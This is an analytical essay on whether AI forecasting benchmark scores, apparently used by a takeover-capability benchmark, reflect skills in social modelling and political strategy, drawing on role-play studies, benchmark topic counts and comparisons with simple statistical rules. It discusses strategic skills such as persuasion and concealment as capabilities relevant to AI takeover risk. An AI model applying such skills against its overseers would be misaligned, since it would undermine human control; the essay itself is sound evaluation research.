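*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) attributes the accuracy of the tournament's superforecasters to cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and stimulating working environments. It does not list skill at influencing people as an explanation.

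### Predicting what the parties to a conflict will do

Tournaments like IARPA's mix questions about bargaining with questions about oil prices and disease outbreaks, so an overall score doesn't show how well someone predicts the behavior of people reacting to one another. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong studied such predictions directly.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with the case of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its new rivals would behave after the government split up the state generator in 1999. Its executives role-played the rivals' managers, but the resulting behaviour was so unlike what they expected that they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost".

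Green then compared three ways of forecasting decisions in six real conflicts, each between a few decision-makers with much at stake. The conflicts included a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, a dispute over revenue between the owners and players of American football teams, and a protest by artists over government support. He chose conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Some participants read a description of the conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list, using only their judgement. A group of 21 game theorists did the same task using their expertise. Other participants took the roles of the parties and acted out the conflict.

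Averaged over the six conflicts, 28% of the unaided forecasts were correct, compared with 37% of the game theorists' and 64% of those from role-playing. The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement depended on one conflict, the only one that did not involve interaction between parties. On the other five, *Role Play Works* reports that game theorists were right 28% of the time and students using unaided judgement 27%. The averages imply that on the remaining conflict game theorists were right about four times in five, and unaided participants about one time in three. *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a commentary on Green's study, calls the game theorists' 28% no better than chance and puts role-playing at 61%.

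Other comparisons gave similar results. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* reports that, in five real situations, role-playing was right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided expert opinion in 16% of 172. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the test to eight conflicts, where accuracy was 31% for 23 game theorists, 32% for students using unaided judgement and 62% for role-playing. These results are not independent, because five of the eight conflicts came from earlier research, and Green had already taken three of his original six from Armstrong. The figures are based on hundreds of forecasts but fewer than a dozen conflicts, so a different selection of conflicts could change the percentages a good deal.

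Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested having forecasters list similar past conflicts and compare them with the present one. These forecasters were right 45% of the time, well above unaided judgement, so past cases help in predicting conflicts too, though less than acting out the conflict does.

These experiments suggest that a good representation of how the parties will react helps forecasters answer some questions, since role-playing adds little except the parties' reactions to one another. A high score on a large set of such questions would be better evidence of social modelling than a high score on riot counts. But the experiments also show that a procedure can produce accurate forecasts without anyone needing a theory of the conflict, because each role-playing group's forecast was simply the decision it reached. Students working alone were right about as often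 as chance, and groups of students who acted out the same conflicts were right about twice as often.

Knowing the theory of strategy did not help much either. A contest in the *Financial Times*, which Bueno de Mesquita quotes from a review by Tetlock, suggests why. Readers chose a number between 0 and 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average guess won. If the others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is 33⅓. If everyone works that out, the best answer falls to about 22, and repeating the argument brings it down to 0, the game-theoretic answer when everyone reasons perfectly. The winning number was about 18. To predict it, a reader had to judge how far other readers would follow the argument, which the theory does not cover.

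Bueno de Mesquita replies that the contestants were trying to win a trip on Concorde. Because many people were likely to tie, he argues, they had reasons to answer a little above 0, so the result does not refute game theory. He also points to hundreds of published predictions from his own and others' game-theoretic models, including some on the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland and European Union decisions. By his account, his model has generally beaten its rivals, though some did better in a large test in 2006, and his newest version beat them only when he later applied it to the same data. He is defending his own work, but his claim is compatible with Green's results, because Green tested game theorists' judgments from descriptions of disputes rather than the predictions of formal models.

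### Accuracy and influence in the same people

None of these studies directly tests whether accurate forecasters do better at negotiating, campaigning or holding office. The nearest evidence concerns influence over the public, and it suggests that accurate forecasters have less of it. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong, Tetlock argues that what works in forecasting is the opposite of what works in the media. Television producers want a combative hedgehog with a dramatic prediction, because a debate between two foxes gets lost in qualifications. CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarises Tetlock's book, mentions a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence.

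Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a less cynical explanation for the hedgehogs' success. Tschoegl forecast the Japanese economy for a bank in Tokyo for six years, and found that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. A hedgehog with an extreme and sincere opinion was useful to them even if he was usually wrong. Under either explanation, forecasters can win attention and clients without being accurate. Gardner and Tetlock add that governments and companies spend vast sums on forecasts but very little on checking them, which makes it easier for inaccurate forecasters to keep their influence.

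Fame differs from skill at building a coalition, and private negotiators may well depend more on accuracy than television pundits do. Still, the measured traits give little reason to expect a strong connection between forecasting accuracy and success in negotiation. Pattern reasoning has a correlation of 0.23 with forecasting accuracy. If it had a correlation of 0.3 with success in negotiation, and were the only thing the two skills had in common, the correlation between them would be 0.23 × 0.3, or about 0.07.

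### From people to models

Even if forecasting accuracy correlates strongly with social modelling and political strategy in people, it might not in language models, whose accuracy may come from different abilities. Telling the Future observes that human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long. Someone who cannot read every local election result relies on a sense of how politicians tend to behave, so an accurate human forecaster has probably shown some judgement of this kind. A model can read the results, so it may not need that judgement. Telling the Future also suggests that models lack much of the tacit knowledge people pick up by living among others, and its writer now considers such knowledge less important to forecasting than he once did.

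The traits measured in the Good Judgment Project also vary differently among models than among people. Numeracy hardly predicted accuracy among the volunteers, partly because nearly all of them found the three test questions easy. Knowledge of political facts could become equally uninformative among models all trained on the same encyclopaedias and newspapers. Belief updating takes persistence in people, but in a model it depends largely on how often somebody runs it.

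The benefits of role-playing may not carry over to AI models either. A student who plays an angry nurse uses her own sense of what is insulting and what is worth striking over, which neither Green nor his participants had to put into words. A model playing the same part needs to have learned those reactions from text. It may have learned them well, but Green's results with people are not evidence that it has.

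## What the benchmark questions ask about

Green's experiments suggest that questions about how parties react to one another are better evidence of social modelling than questions about riot counts. If so, how much a benchmark score reveals about social modelling depends partly on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

### The mix of topics on ForecastBench

ForecastBench draws the questions for each round from a much larger bank. Karger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort this bank by topic when they introduced the benchmark. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the topic counts as evidence that forecasting benchmarks concentrate on narrow topics.

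| Topic | Dataset questions | Market questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 3,220 | 133 | 3,353 |
| Economics and business | 675 | 224 | 899 |
| Sports | 137 | 551 | 688 |
| Politics and governance | 0 | 335 | 335 |
| Healthcare and biology | 215 | 82 | 297 |
| Science and technology | 1 | 258 | 259 |
| Arts and recreation | 0 | 117 | 117 |
| Environment and energy | 52 | 46 | 98 |
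| Other | 75 | 281 | 356 |
| Total | 4,375 | 2,027 | 6,402 |

The conflict database ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,402 questions, just over half. Only 335, about 5%, were classed as politics and governance, and all of them came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which supplied more questions about sports (551).

Nearly all the "Security and defence" questions come from ACLED templates, although the category sounds close to political strategy. One asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's figure. That number depends on the decisions of thousands of people, and how the police treat one march affects who turns up for the next. But recent figures are a good starting point for a forecast, as they are for the question about riots in the Philippines. Paleka and colleagues found that all the dataset questions follow a few such templates,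 and they compare answering them to time-series prediction.

To build a test from the bank, Karger and colleagues take an equal number of questions from each source, and within a source they aim for equal numbers from each topic. If the organisers still divide the 250 dataset questions in each round evenly among their five sources, ACLED supplies about 50 of them. Since dataset and market questions have equal weight, ACLED then accounts for about 10% of the overall score, although it supplies 50% of the bank.

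The same rules give politics a weight almost equal to its share of the question bank. The three large market sources each cover nine topics, so an even draw across topics gives politics about a ninth of the market half, or roughly 6% of the overall score.

Equal weighting also gives each market question in the superforecasters' score about nine times the weight of a dataset question. That score is based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that recomputes the benchmark's scores from its published data. A few surprising elections or ceasefires could therefore move the overall score noticeably.

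Topic labels are only a rough guide to whether a question calls for social modelling. A question about export controls on AI might go under science and technology, although the answer depends on what a government decides. By contrast, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that many market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing". It takes two examples from the Forecasting Research Institute's footnotes: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can approach the first with sports statistics and the second with climate records.

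Many market questions, like the one about India and Pakistan, are also nearly settled when the forecaster sees them. Dominus found that half had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

The political questions are also not independent of one another. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that has to forecast American politics and economics in 2025 from September 2024. The presidential election affects many of the answers, so a model that simply assumed the right winner would look like an expert on topics from student loans to tariffs. A few hundred political questions may therefore provide far fewer separate tests of political understanding.

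ForecastBench's dataset questions have horizons from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment points out that most of those resolved so far have short horizons. Politicians often spend years building up a party faction or placing allies in a ministry, and a score based mainly on forecasts of the next few weeks or months is little evidence of whether a model can foresee the results.

The dataset questions may soon change, as the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that it would introduce an updated set that autumn. It did not say what the new questions would ask about. It still listed the same nine sources as in 2024, and Dominus describes the same sources and an even split in August. The announcement alone is therefore no reason to expect a larger share of questions about politics.

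### Other forecasting benchmarks

FutureEval, Metaculus's benchmark, covers science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI. Metaculus (2026) describes three parts: a leaderboard of AI models that answer Metaculus questions using a standard prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own forecasting systems for $175,000 a year in prizes, and human forecasts for comparison. The launch announcement does not list the number of questions per topic. People write the questions, so they don't follow templates like ForecastBench's, but a geopolitics question could still be about anything from a coalition negotiation to the date of a state visit.

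*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares ForecastBench and Metaculus' AI tournaments with a third live benchmark, Prophet Arena. According to the paper, Prophet Arena also takes its questions from prediction markets but fixes the news sources that models can use. This reduces the advantage of searching well, but leaves the choice of topics to the markets' traders. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sports, and that markets in general have too many questions about American politics, economics and sports.

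Alur and colleagues, who work for the investment firm Bridgewater, complain that all three benchmarks contain questions irrelevant to policy and the economy. ForecastBench has asked about the ratings of professional chess players, and the Metaculus series has asked about podcast rankings. Questions about chess ratings are equally irrelevant to judging whether a model could keep a government's cabinet united.

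Researchers could get more political questions by writing them from news articles, as the developers of some benchmarks do. But newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't, and the resulting questions can be too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from one such benchmark about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in that benchmark are of this kind, though they admit that the judgement is subjective.

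### Benchmarks aimed at social dynamics

Some newer benchmarks try to test social understanding directly. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian et al., 2026) uses five real events: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on TikTok's sale or ban, the threatened removal of the computer maker Super Micro from NASDAQ, and President Trump's tariffs. For each event, a program assembles a timeline from news reports and posts on five social media platforms, keeping facts separate from public opinion. At each of 25 dates in the timeline, the model is given everything before that date and forecasts what comes after.

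These events are over, so a model might remember how they ended. Wang and colleagues therefore replace every name in an event and shift all its dates by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models try to identify the disguised event, and the program revises the disguise if their guesses are too close. When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, scores on the probability questions rose by only one point on average. They conclude that the tested models were not relying on memory of who was involved. The scores would also have changed little if the tested models had recognised the disguised events, but this is less likely because the three checking models failed to identify them.

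SocietyBench asks two kinds of question. One asks for the probability that an event will happen within a given window, and the other asks for the date of an event that does happen. The score on the probability questions is

100 × (1 − weighted average of |forecast − outcome|),

with less weight on distant events and very short windows. Wang and colleagues call it a calibration score, but it measures how close each forecast is to the outcome, which also depends on discrimination. Like the Brier Index on a single question, it rewards exaggerated forecasts. Wang and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by rescoring the answers with the Brier score and another rule that rewards honesty, and the models stayed in the same order.

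A model that always answers 50% scores 50 on the probability questions, and one that always picks the middle of the possible dates scores about 50 on the timing questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first of six models with an average of 75.0, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 70.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 66.3. The other three scored between 63 and 64. Two simple rules that used no language model scored lower than all six.

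Every model worked from the same timeline without searching the web, so better news gathering cannot explain GPT-5.5's lead. This makes SocietyBench more informative about social modelling than an ordinary live contest. But the models' timing scores varied widely between events. On the library dispute, all six scored between 55.6 and 63.2, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4 on the TikTok case and 85.4 on the tariffs. Courts and governments announce many of their deadlines in advance, while an online dispute has no scheduled dates, so some of the higher scores may come from reading dates off the timeline.

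Wang and colleagues also tested three more elaborate systems, all built on Doubao, one of the weaker models. None beat Doubao alone. One of them, MiroFish, forecasts by simulating a society of many interacting characters, which resembles the role-playing that worked so well for Green. This is only one result with one underlying model, but it doesn't support the idea that role-playing helps models as much as it helps people.

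Wang and colleagues call their disguised timelines a "counterfactual social world", which can be misleading because only the names and dates differ from reality. The model never has to predict how events would have gone if the library had apologised sooner, as it would for a causal question.

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can predict how public beliefs change after an event. Its benchmark has over 12,000 data points from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. The target is what traders will believe, but a model can sometimes predict this without reasoning about the traders. For example, if a court blocks a merger, the price of a contract on that merger will fall because the merger has become less likely. A model can predict that fall by judging how the ruling affects the merger.

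*GLARE* (2026) introduces a benchmark made from transcripts of real meetings, including parliamentary ones. A language model writes questions about decisions, disagreements, priorities and who will get which task, and another step cuts off the transcript before the passage that gives the answer. Predicting that a committee member will object to a proposal is much closer to a party whip's work than predicting a share price is. However, language models also write the reference answers, so the test can include wrong answers where they misread a meeting.

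*SocioBench* (2025) gives a model a person's demographic details and asks it to answer an international social survey as that person would, instead of making a forecast. This tests whether the model knows what people of different ages and countries believe, which is one part of social modelling. It doesn't test how people react to one another, because respondents fill in a survey alone.

### Which strategic skills the questions sample

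A benchmark could have plenty of political questions and still test only part of political strategy. The table below rates whether a typical forecasting question tests each of eight skills a political strategist needs. The ratings are judgements based on what a forecaster has to do to answer well. Four of the examples come from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a record of forecasts on one of the platforms that supply ForecastBench. Karger and colleagues give the questions about the Democrats and Niger, and Paleka and colleagues quote the gym question from the platform Manifold. The India and Pakistan question comes from ForecastBench's September 2025 round.

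| Skill | Does a usual question sample it? | Real question | What the forecaster does and does not have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading incentives | Indirectly | Will the US government adopt new export controls aimed at frontier AI development by 31 July 2026? (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | Officials' aims matter, but announcements and the rarity of such rules may be enough |
| Judging commitment | Indirectly | Will the Cambodia–Thailand conflict cause at least 20 deaths in a period starting on 4 November 2025? (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | It helps to know whether either side means its threats, but recent death counts help too |
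| Building coalitions | Indirectly | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | Polls and past results can stand in for knowing which groups will unite, and the forecaster does not have to unite them |
| Timing | Directly, but only when others will act | When will a ceasefire or peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine first take effect? (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | The forecaster predicts a date but does not choose when to make an offer |
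| Bargaining | Indirectly | Will at least two European NATO members sign arms contracts worth over €1 billion each with non-European suppliers by 31 July 2026? (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | The forecaster judges whether deals will close but makes no offers |
| Persuasion | Not at all | Will I go to the gym today? | The forecaster guesses whether the person will go and does not have to talk them into it |
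| Concealment | Not at all | Will hostilities between India and Pakistan cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by 30 September 2025? | Governments may hide their losses, but the forecaster has nothing to hide |
| Choosing goals | Not at all | Will the number of protests in Niger rise by at least 10%? | The template fixes the event, the threshold and the date |

Questions rated "indirectly" vary widely in how much they involve social modelling. The export control question has few precedents, which leaves a lot of room for reasoning about officials, while the casualty question can often be answered with arithmetic. The forecast doesn't show which method the forecaster used for either question. A benchmark with many questions like the first and few like the second would test social modelling better, even if the table gave both the same rating.

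Adding more political questions to these benchmarks would not make them measure the last three skills. None of them tests whether a model can persuade a colleague or keep a secret.

### What Good Judgment says is missing

Good Judgment's list of omissions concerns the work of professional forecasters, and only some of it bears on political strategy. Its first item is that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while most of Good Judgment's clients want probabilities for several possible outcomes or for a range of values, with reasons. If a party leader is told that a bill has a 70% chance of passing, this could mean that she can expect to win by thirty votes unless a scandal breaks, or that she can expect to win by one vote, in which case she should lobby undecided legislators. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced quantile questions for autumn 2026. For these, forecasters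 would give, for instance, the number of votes that the bill has only a 10% chance of falling below.

Good Judgment also objects that the benchmark does not capture the value of working in teams, combining forecasts in sophisticated ways, or updating a forecast as news arrives. Strategists do have to update, since a rival's resignation may call for a new plan. But a test with more updating would also give more credit for following the news, which helped frequent updaters in the Good Judgment Project. Adding updates could make the benchmark more realistic but its scores harder to interpret.

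Of the skills the benchmarks leave out, choosing which questions to ask is the closest to strategy. A leader who asks only whether her bill will pass may overlook that the opposition is preparing to challenge it in court. Good Judgment reports that when it had AI models write forecasting questions, they assumed data that did not exist, set ambiguous conditions for settling the answer and missed the political context that would make a question useful. It does not report how often the models made these mistakes.

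Good Judgment also has a commercial interest here. Its superforecasters work in teams, update their estimates and help clients frame questions, so its list of what the benchmark lacks is close to a list of its services. Its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, also weakens the contrast it draws between dataset questions and its own work. One question on the site, *What will be the value of the FAO Food Price Index* (2025), is about a figure that the UN's food agency publishes every month, and it links to the historical data. Still, anyone can confirm that ForecastBench's questions are yes-or-no and that the organisers choose them.

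In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment proposes a new forecasting competition with continual updating, several question formats, different time horizons and topics nominated by public and private decision-makers. This would probably produce more questions about what governments and rivals will do, but a model could still win without having to influence anyone.

### Whether a skewed sample can track a general skill

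A test can measure more than it samples. A forty-word vocabulary test can give a good estimate of how many thousands of words someone knows, because people who know the rare words on the list usually know others too. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge a similar case in AI. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains a great many dog breeds, yet models trained on it learn visual features useful for other images. A benchmark full of riot counts and share prices might likewise rank models correctly on political questions.

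Paleka and colleagues reply that there is little evidence of such transfer for forecasting benchmarks. Alur and colleagues, summarising research on people, add that forecasting skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another. On SocietyBench, GPT-5.5 had the highest combined score on four of the five events and stayed ahead whichever event Wang and colleagues left out, which suggests some general ability. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had the best timing score of the six models on the conflict with Iran and the worst on the tariffs. With only six models and five events, chance could explain some reversals like this.

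Anyone defending TakeOverBench's use of the scores would first have to show that models' scores on ACLED, share-price and sports questions predict their scores on questions that depend on political decisions, such as whether a rebel group will accept terms. The models would have to answer while the questions were still open and without access to crowd forecasts, since copying those could produce good scores on both sets. The test would also need to compare these scores with scores in an unrelated subject, such as mathematics. If mathematics scores predicted success on the political questions equally well, scores on the riot-count questions would be measuring general ability.

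Even a strong result would only connect one kind of forecasting with another. The questions do not test persuading, concealing or choosing goals. Separate evidence would have to show that models with higher forecasting scores are also better at these skills, again by more than their general ability would predict.

The connection would also have to hold after developers train models for the benchmark. Good Judgment notes that developers now know the sources and format of the dataset questions and have every reason to prepare for them. A developer could fit a model closely to ACLED's monthly counts, which would raise its overall score even if its modelling of politicians had not improved.

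## Comparisons with simple statistical rules

ACLED's monthly counts go back far enough for a developer to fit a model to them, but a one-line formula can use the same history. Forecasters often compare their models with three such formulas. None of them contains information about what people want or plan, so if one scores nearly as well as a language model, the model's score is poor evidence of social modelling.

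The no-change rule predicts that things will stay as they are. It suits questions about offices, laws and alliances, which usually last for years and then change on a single day. For example, it gives a probability at or near zero that a minister will resign this month. The past-frequency rule predicts that an event will happen as often as it has before. It suits recurring events, such as riots and vetoes. If riots in a country exceeded their yearly average in 9 of the last 30 months, this rule gives a 30% chance that they will do so next month.

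The random walk takes the latest value of a series and adds noise that is equally likely to raise or lower it. It suits prices and exchange rates. Suppose a euro costs $1.10 and its price typically moves by 0.5% a day. A forecaster can estimate the chance that it will be above $1.12 after 20 trading days without considering the central bank. The typical movement over that period is 0.5% × √20, or about 2.2%, because some of the ups and downs cancel out. The euro has to gain about 1.8% to reach $1.12, so if the movements follow a bell curve, the chance is about 21%.

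### Eight events in a hundred

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about whether something will change, such as whether a leader will lose office by a given date, and 8 resolve yes.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
| Always says 0% | 0.08 | 71.7 |
| Always says 8% | 0.0736 | 72.9 |
| A language model | 0.070 | 73.5 |

The model's Brier score of 0.070 is about 5% lower than the 0.0736 achieved by always forecasting 8%. It is 72% lower than the score from always guessing 50%, but a forecaster who knows only that such changes are rare would get nearly all of that improvement.

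That 5% could depend on a single question. The model would score 0.070 if it gave 30% to one of the eight events that happened and 8% to everything else. The higher forecast could reflect an understanding of that leader's predicament or a report that he was ill.

The 8% rule has an unfair advantage because nobody knows beforehand how many questions will resolve yes, but a rough estimate is good enough. Someone who estimated 12% from earlier years and gave that forecast for every question would score 0.0752, still far closer to the model's score than to that of the uninformed guess.

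Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). This is 0.25 when *b* is 50% but only 0.0475 when it is 5%. A raw score therefore means little unless the reader knows how often the events happened.

A small gain over the rule can still reflect real insight into people. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question for each on whether he will become pope. Giving every cardinal 1% results in a Brier score of 0.0099. A forecaster who knows much more about the Church gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. This improves the score only to 0.0085 and raises the Brier Index from 90.1 to 90.8. The gain is small because most of the questions concern cardinals with almost no chance of winning, and both forecasters do well on those.

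### Simple rules on ForecastBench

The comparison with "always 50%" is therefore weak, though it is built into ForecastBench's scale. Karger and colleagues also used 50% to fill in any forecast that a model failed to give on a dataset question. In their 2024 results, on the dataset questions that people had also answered, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.118. The highest-ranked versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.138 and 0.167. All three scores are much better than the 0.25 that results from always forecasting 50%.

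A rule that forecasts the past frequency of yes for every question gets a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*) when the same share *b* of the new questions resolve yes. If about 21% of the questions had resolved yes, always forecasting 21% would have matched GPT-4. The rule would have matched Claude if the share had been 17%, and the superforecasters if it had been 14%. Using a separate frequency for each question template would improve the score further if those frequencies differed.

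The models' later progress on these questions fits the same explanation. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions. It suggested that language models may have an advantage on such questions because they require looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. An entry can outrank the superforecasters by doing this work faster and more thoroughly, without knowing more about politics.

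ForecastBench's naive forecaster is much harder to beat on market questions because it repeats the market price, which already includes the judgement of many traders. An uninformed guess is still a useful comparison on these questions. According to Dominus, ForecastBench's baseline models score 51.5 on them when they don't see the price, barely above 50. Most of the benchmark's political questions are in the market half.

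The evidence for the models is better on SocietyBench. All six language models beat two simple rules, so they extracted something from the news reports that the rules could not.

### Conflict forecasting

Forecasters of armed conflict have tested simple rules over many years of data. VIEWS, an early-warning system developed by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, has held two competitions for predicting conflict deaths. Entrants in the first predicted the change in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that, on common measures of accuracy, most entries did worse than a model that always predicted no change. They still consider complex models the best individual tools for predicting changes in deaths.

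The second competition covered July 2024 to June 2025 and had 13 teams. Teams gave a probability distribution for the number of deaths in state-based conflict each month, either by country or by square of land about 55 kilometres across. That number is zero in 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months, so a forecast of zero is usually right.

The organisers supplied several rules for comparison. One always predicts zero deaths, and another takes the last month on record and adds a little noise. A third, which they call conflictology, treats the past 12 months as equally likely versions of the coming month. Meteorologists have long used the same method with past weather. The organisers added conflictology after the competition had begun, on the advice of its scoring committee. Two of the competitors had already entered a model built on the same idea.

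In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) compare their own entry with these rules in Africa and the Middle East. Their model combines many decision trees, which sort past cases by features such as recent deaths nearby. The score, where lower is better, extends the Brier score to counts. For each possible number of deaths, it takes the forecast probability of at most that many deaths, subtracts 1 if there were at most that many and 0 if there were more, and squares the result. It then adds up the squares.

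| Year | Always zero | Last month on record | Past 12 months | Past 12 months, with neighbouring squares | Past 20 years | Tree model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.386 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.144 | 0.130 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.144 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.115 | 0.101 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.940 | 0.925 |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.457 | 1.142 | 1.131 | 1.137 | 1.127 |
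| 2023 | 0.224 | 9.750 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.215 |

The tree model beat every rule in every year. Its lead over the best rule was about 10% in 2018, 4 or 5% in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and less than 0.5% in 2021 and 2022. The scores mostly reflect how many people died. Across the six years, the tree model's score was almost perfectly correlated with the number of deaths, so its rise from 0.130 in 2018 to 1.127 in 2022 is almost no evidence that the model became worse at forecasting.

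Mittermaier and colleagues argue that small leads like these can reflect large differences in quality. They generated artificial forecasts of varying accuracy and found that, because so many squares are peaceful, even a big improvement barely changes the average score, as in the example of the hundred cardinals. A model with a narrow lead over a rule may therefore have learned little, or it may have learned a lot about the few squares with conflict.

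These forecasts covered years that were already over. In the live competition the rules did better, at least for a time. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reported that conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares in February 2025, four months before the competition ended. Mittermaier and colleagues' models later ranked first among the entries for squares. Conflictology was a benchmark, not an entry, so that ranking doesn't show whether the models overtook it.

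None of these entries was a general-purpose language model, so the results can't be used to judge how well one would do. But they show that a rule with no information about any army or government can outperform all the specialists in a field of entrants, even on a subject that sounds highly political. Similarly, Tetlock's experts did slightly worse on average than rules that predicted more of the same.

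### What a win over a rule shows

Vesco writes in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* that complex models of conflict "are likely picking up a signal from the social world". This is reasonable, because a model that repeatedly beats a rule must be using information that the rule leaves out. But that information need not concern anyone's aims. The tree model beats the rules using past violence, geography, natural resources, population, climate, vegetation and some economic data. It has no data on what a commander intends or whether two militias trust each other.

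The model has partly learned that violence tends to occur near other violence. Mittermaier and colleagues say that it predicts a raised risk for squares close to active fighting, but cannot reliably identify which of those squares will see deaths. It is also better at predicting where people will die than when, although timing would matter a great deal to a rebel leader planning an offensive.

Beating a simple rule is only a first test for a language model. A harder test would be to compare it with a statistical model that has the same figures but cannot use text. If the language model is more accurate there too, its advantage must come from something in the text, which might be a politician's motives or just more recent news.

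### Series that nobody can predict

Losing to a simple rule can be just as hard to interpret. The classic case is *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), in which the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading exchange-rate models of the time on the dollar's value against the German mark, the yen and the pound, at horizons of up to a year. The models did no better than a random walk, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the true future values of their economic inputs, such as interest rates.

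Economists may know a good deal about central banks and still fail to predict exchange rates, because traders study central banks too. If traders expect an interest rate rise to strengthen a currency, they buy it immediately and its price goes up. Later price movements are mostly ones that nobody foresaw. Even a forecaster who understood a finance minister perfectly might be unable to say whether the currency will be higher next month, because the price already reflects what everyone else understands about the minister.

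Share prices present the same difficulty. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall, the best possible forecast is 50%, and a brilliant forecaster gets the same Brier score of 0.25 as an ignorant one. Someone who can correctly identify shares with a 52% chance of rising does barely better, with an expected Brier score of 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496 and a Brier Index of 50.04. A trader could make a lot of money from that advantage, but it is too small to show up on a forecasting leaderboard.

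A language model's failure to beat the random walk on ForecastBench's share-price questions is no evidence that it misunderstands people. Beating it on a few hundred such questions is not evidence of understanding either, because luck can easily produce a bigger lead than any real skill would.

### Choosing the right history

Defenders of forecasting scores can reasonably reply that someone has to choose which past events to count, a set statisticians call the reference class. Suppose half of a test's questions concern governments with secure majorities, of which 5% fall within the period, and half concern governments with majorities of one or two seats, of which 45% fall. A rule that treats them all alike gives a forecast of 25% every time and has an expected score of 0.1875. Separating the two groups takes some knowledge of how governments fall, and it improves the expected score by 21%,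 to 0.1475.

The conflict results support this reply. Three of the rules in the table differ only in which history they use: the past year in the same square, the past year with the neighbouring squares added, or the past 20 years. In all six years, the gap between the best and worst of these three was bigger than the gap between the best of them and the tree model. Adding the neighbours worked best from 2019 to 2022, and the longer history worked best in 2018 and 2023.

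A computer can choose a reference class without knowing any politics. One entry in the VIEWS competition, by Drauz and Becker, forecasts each country from its own recent months, and a program chooses how many months to use for each country and forecast horizon. The program can test these choices because every country has hundreds of months of data. A party that splits over a new issue has no such record. The forecaster has to decide whether the split is more like earlier splits over religion or earlier quarrels over who should lead, and making that choice well is much closer to social modelling.

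The choice of baseline rule therefore matters in any test of language models. If researchers pick the rule after seeing the outcomes, they can try twenty reference classes and report whichever suits their argument. They should choose several rules beforehand, since beating only a badly chosen one is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### When the past misleads

In the conflict table, the rule based on the last month on record scored 9.750 for 2023, over 40 times worse than always predicting zero. Its last month of data was October 2022, so it predicted that month's death toll for every month of 2023. The likely cause of the error is the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, where extremely heavy fighting that October gave way to a peace agreement on 2 November.

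A forecaster who knew in October that peace talks were starting, and judged that both sides were ready to sign, had good reason to abandon the rule. Understanding the parties should help most in cases like this, when the process that produced the past figures has stopped. However, the rule that always predicts zero also did well in 2023, and it uses no information about Ethiopia. Reading about the agreement a few days later would also have given a forecaster enough reason to stop relying on past figures.

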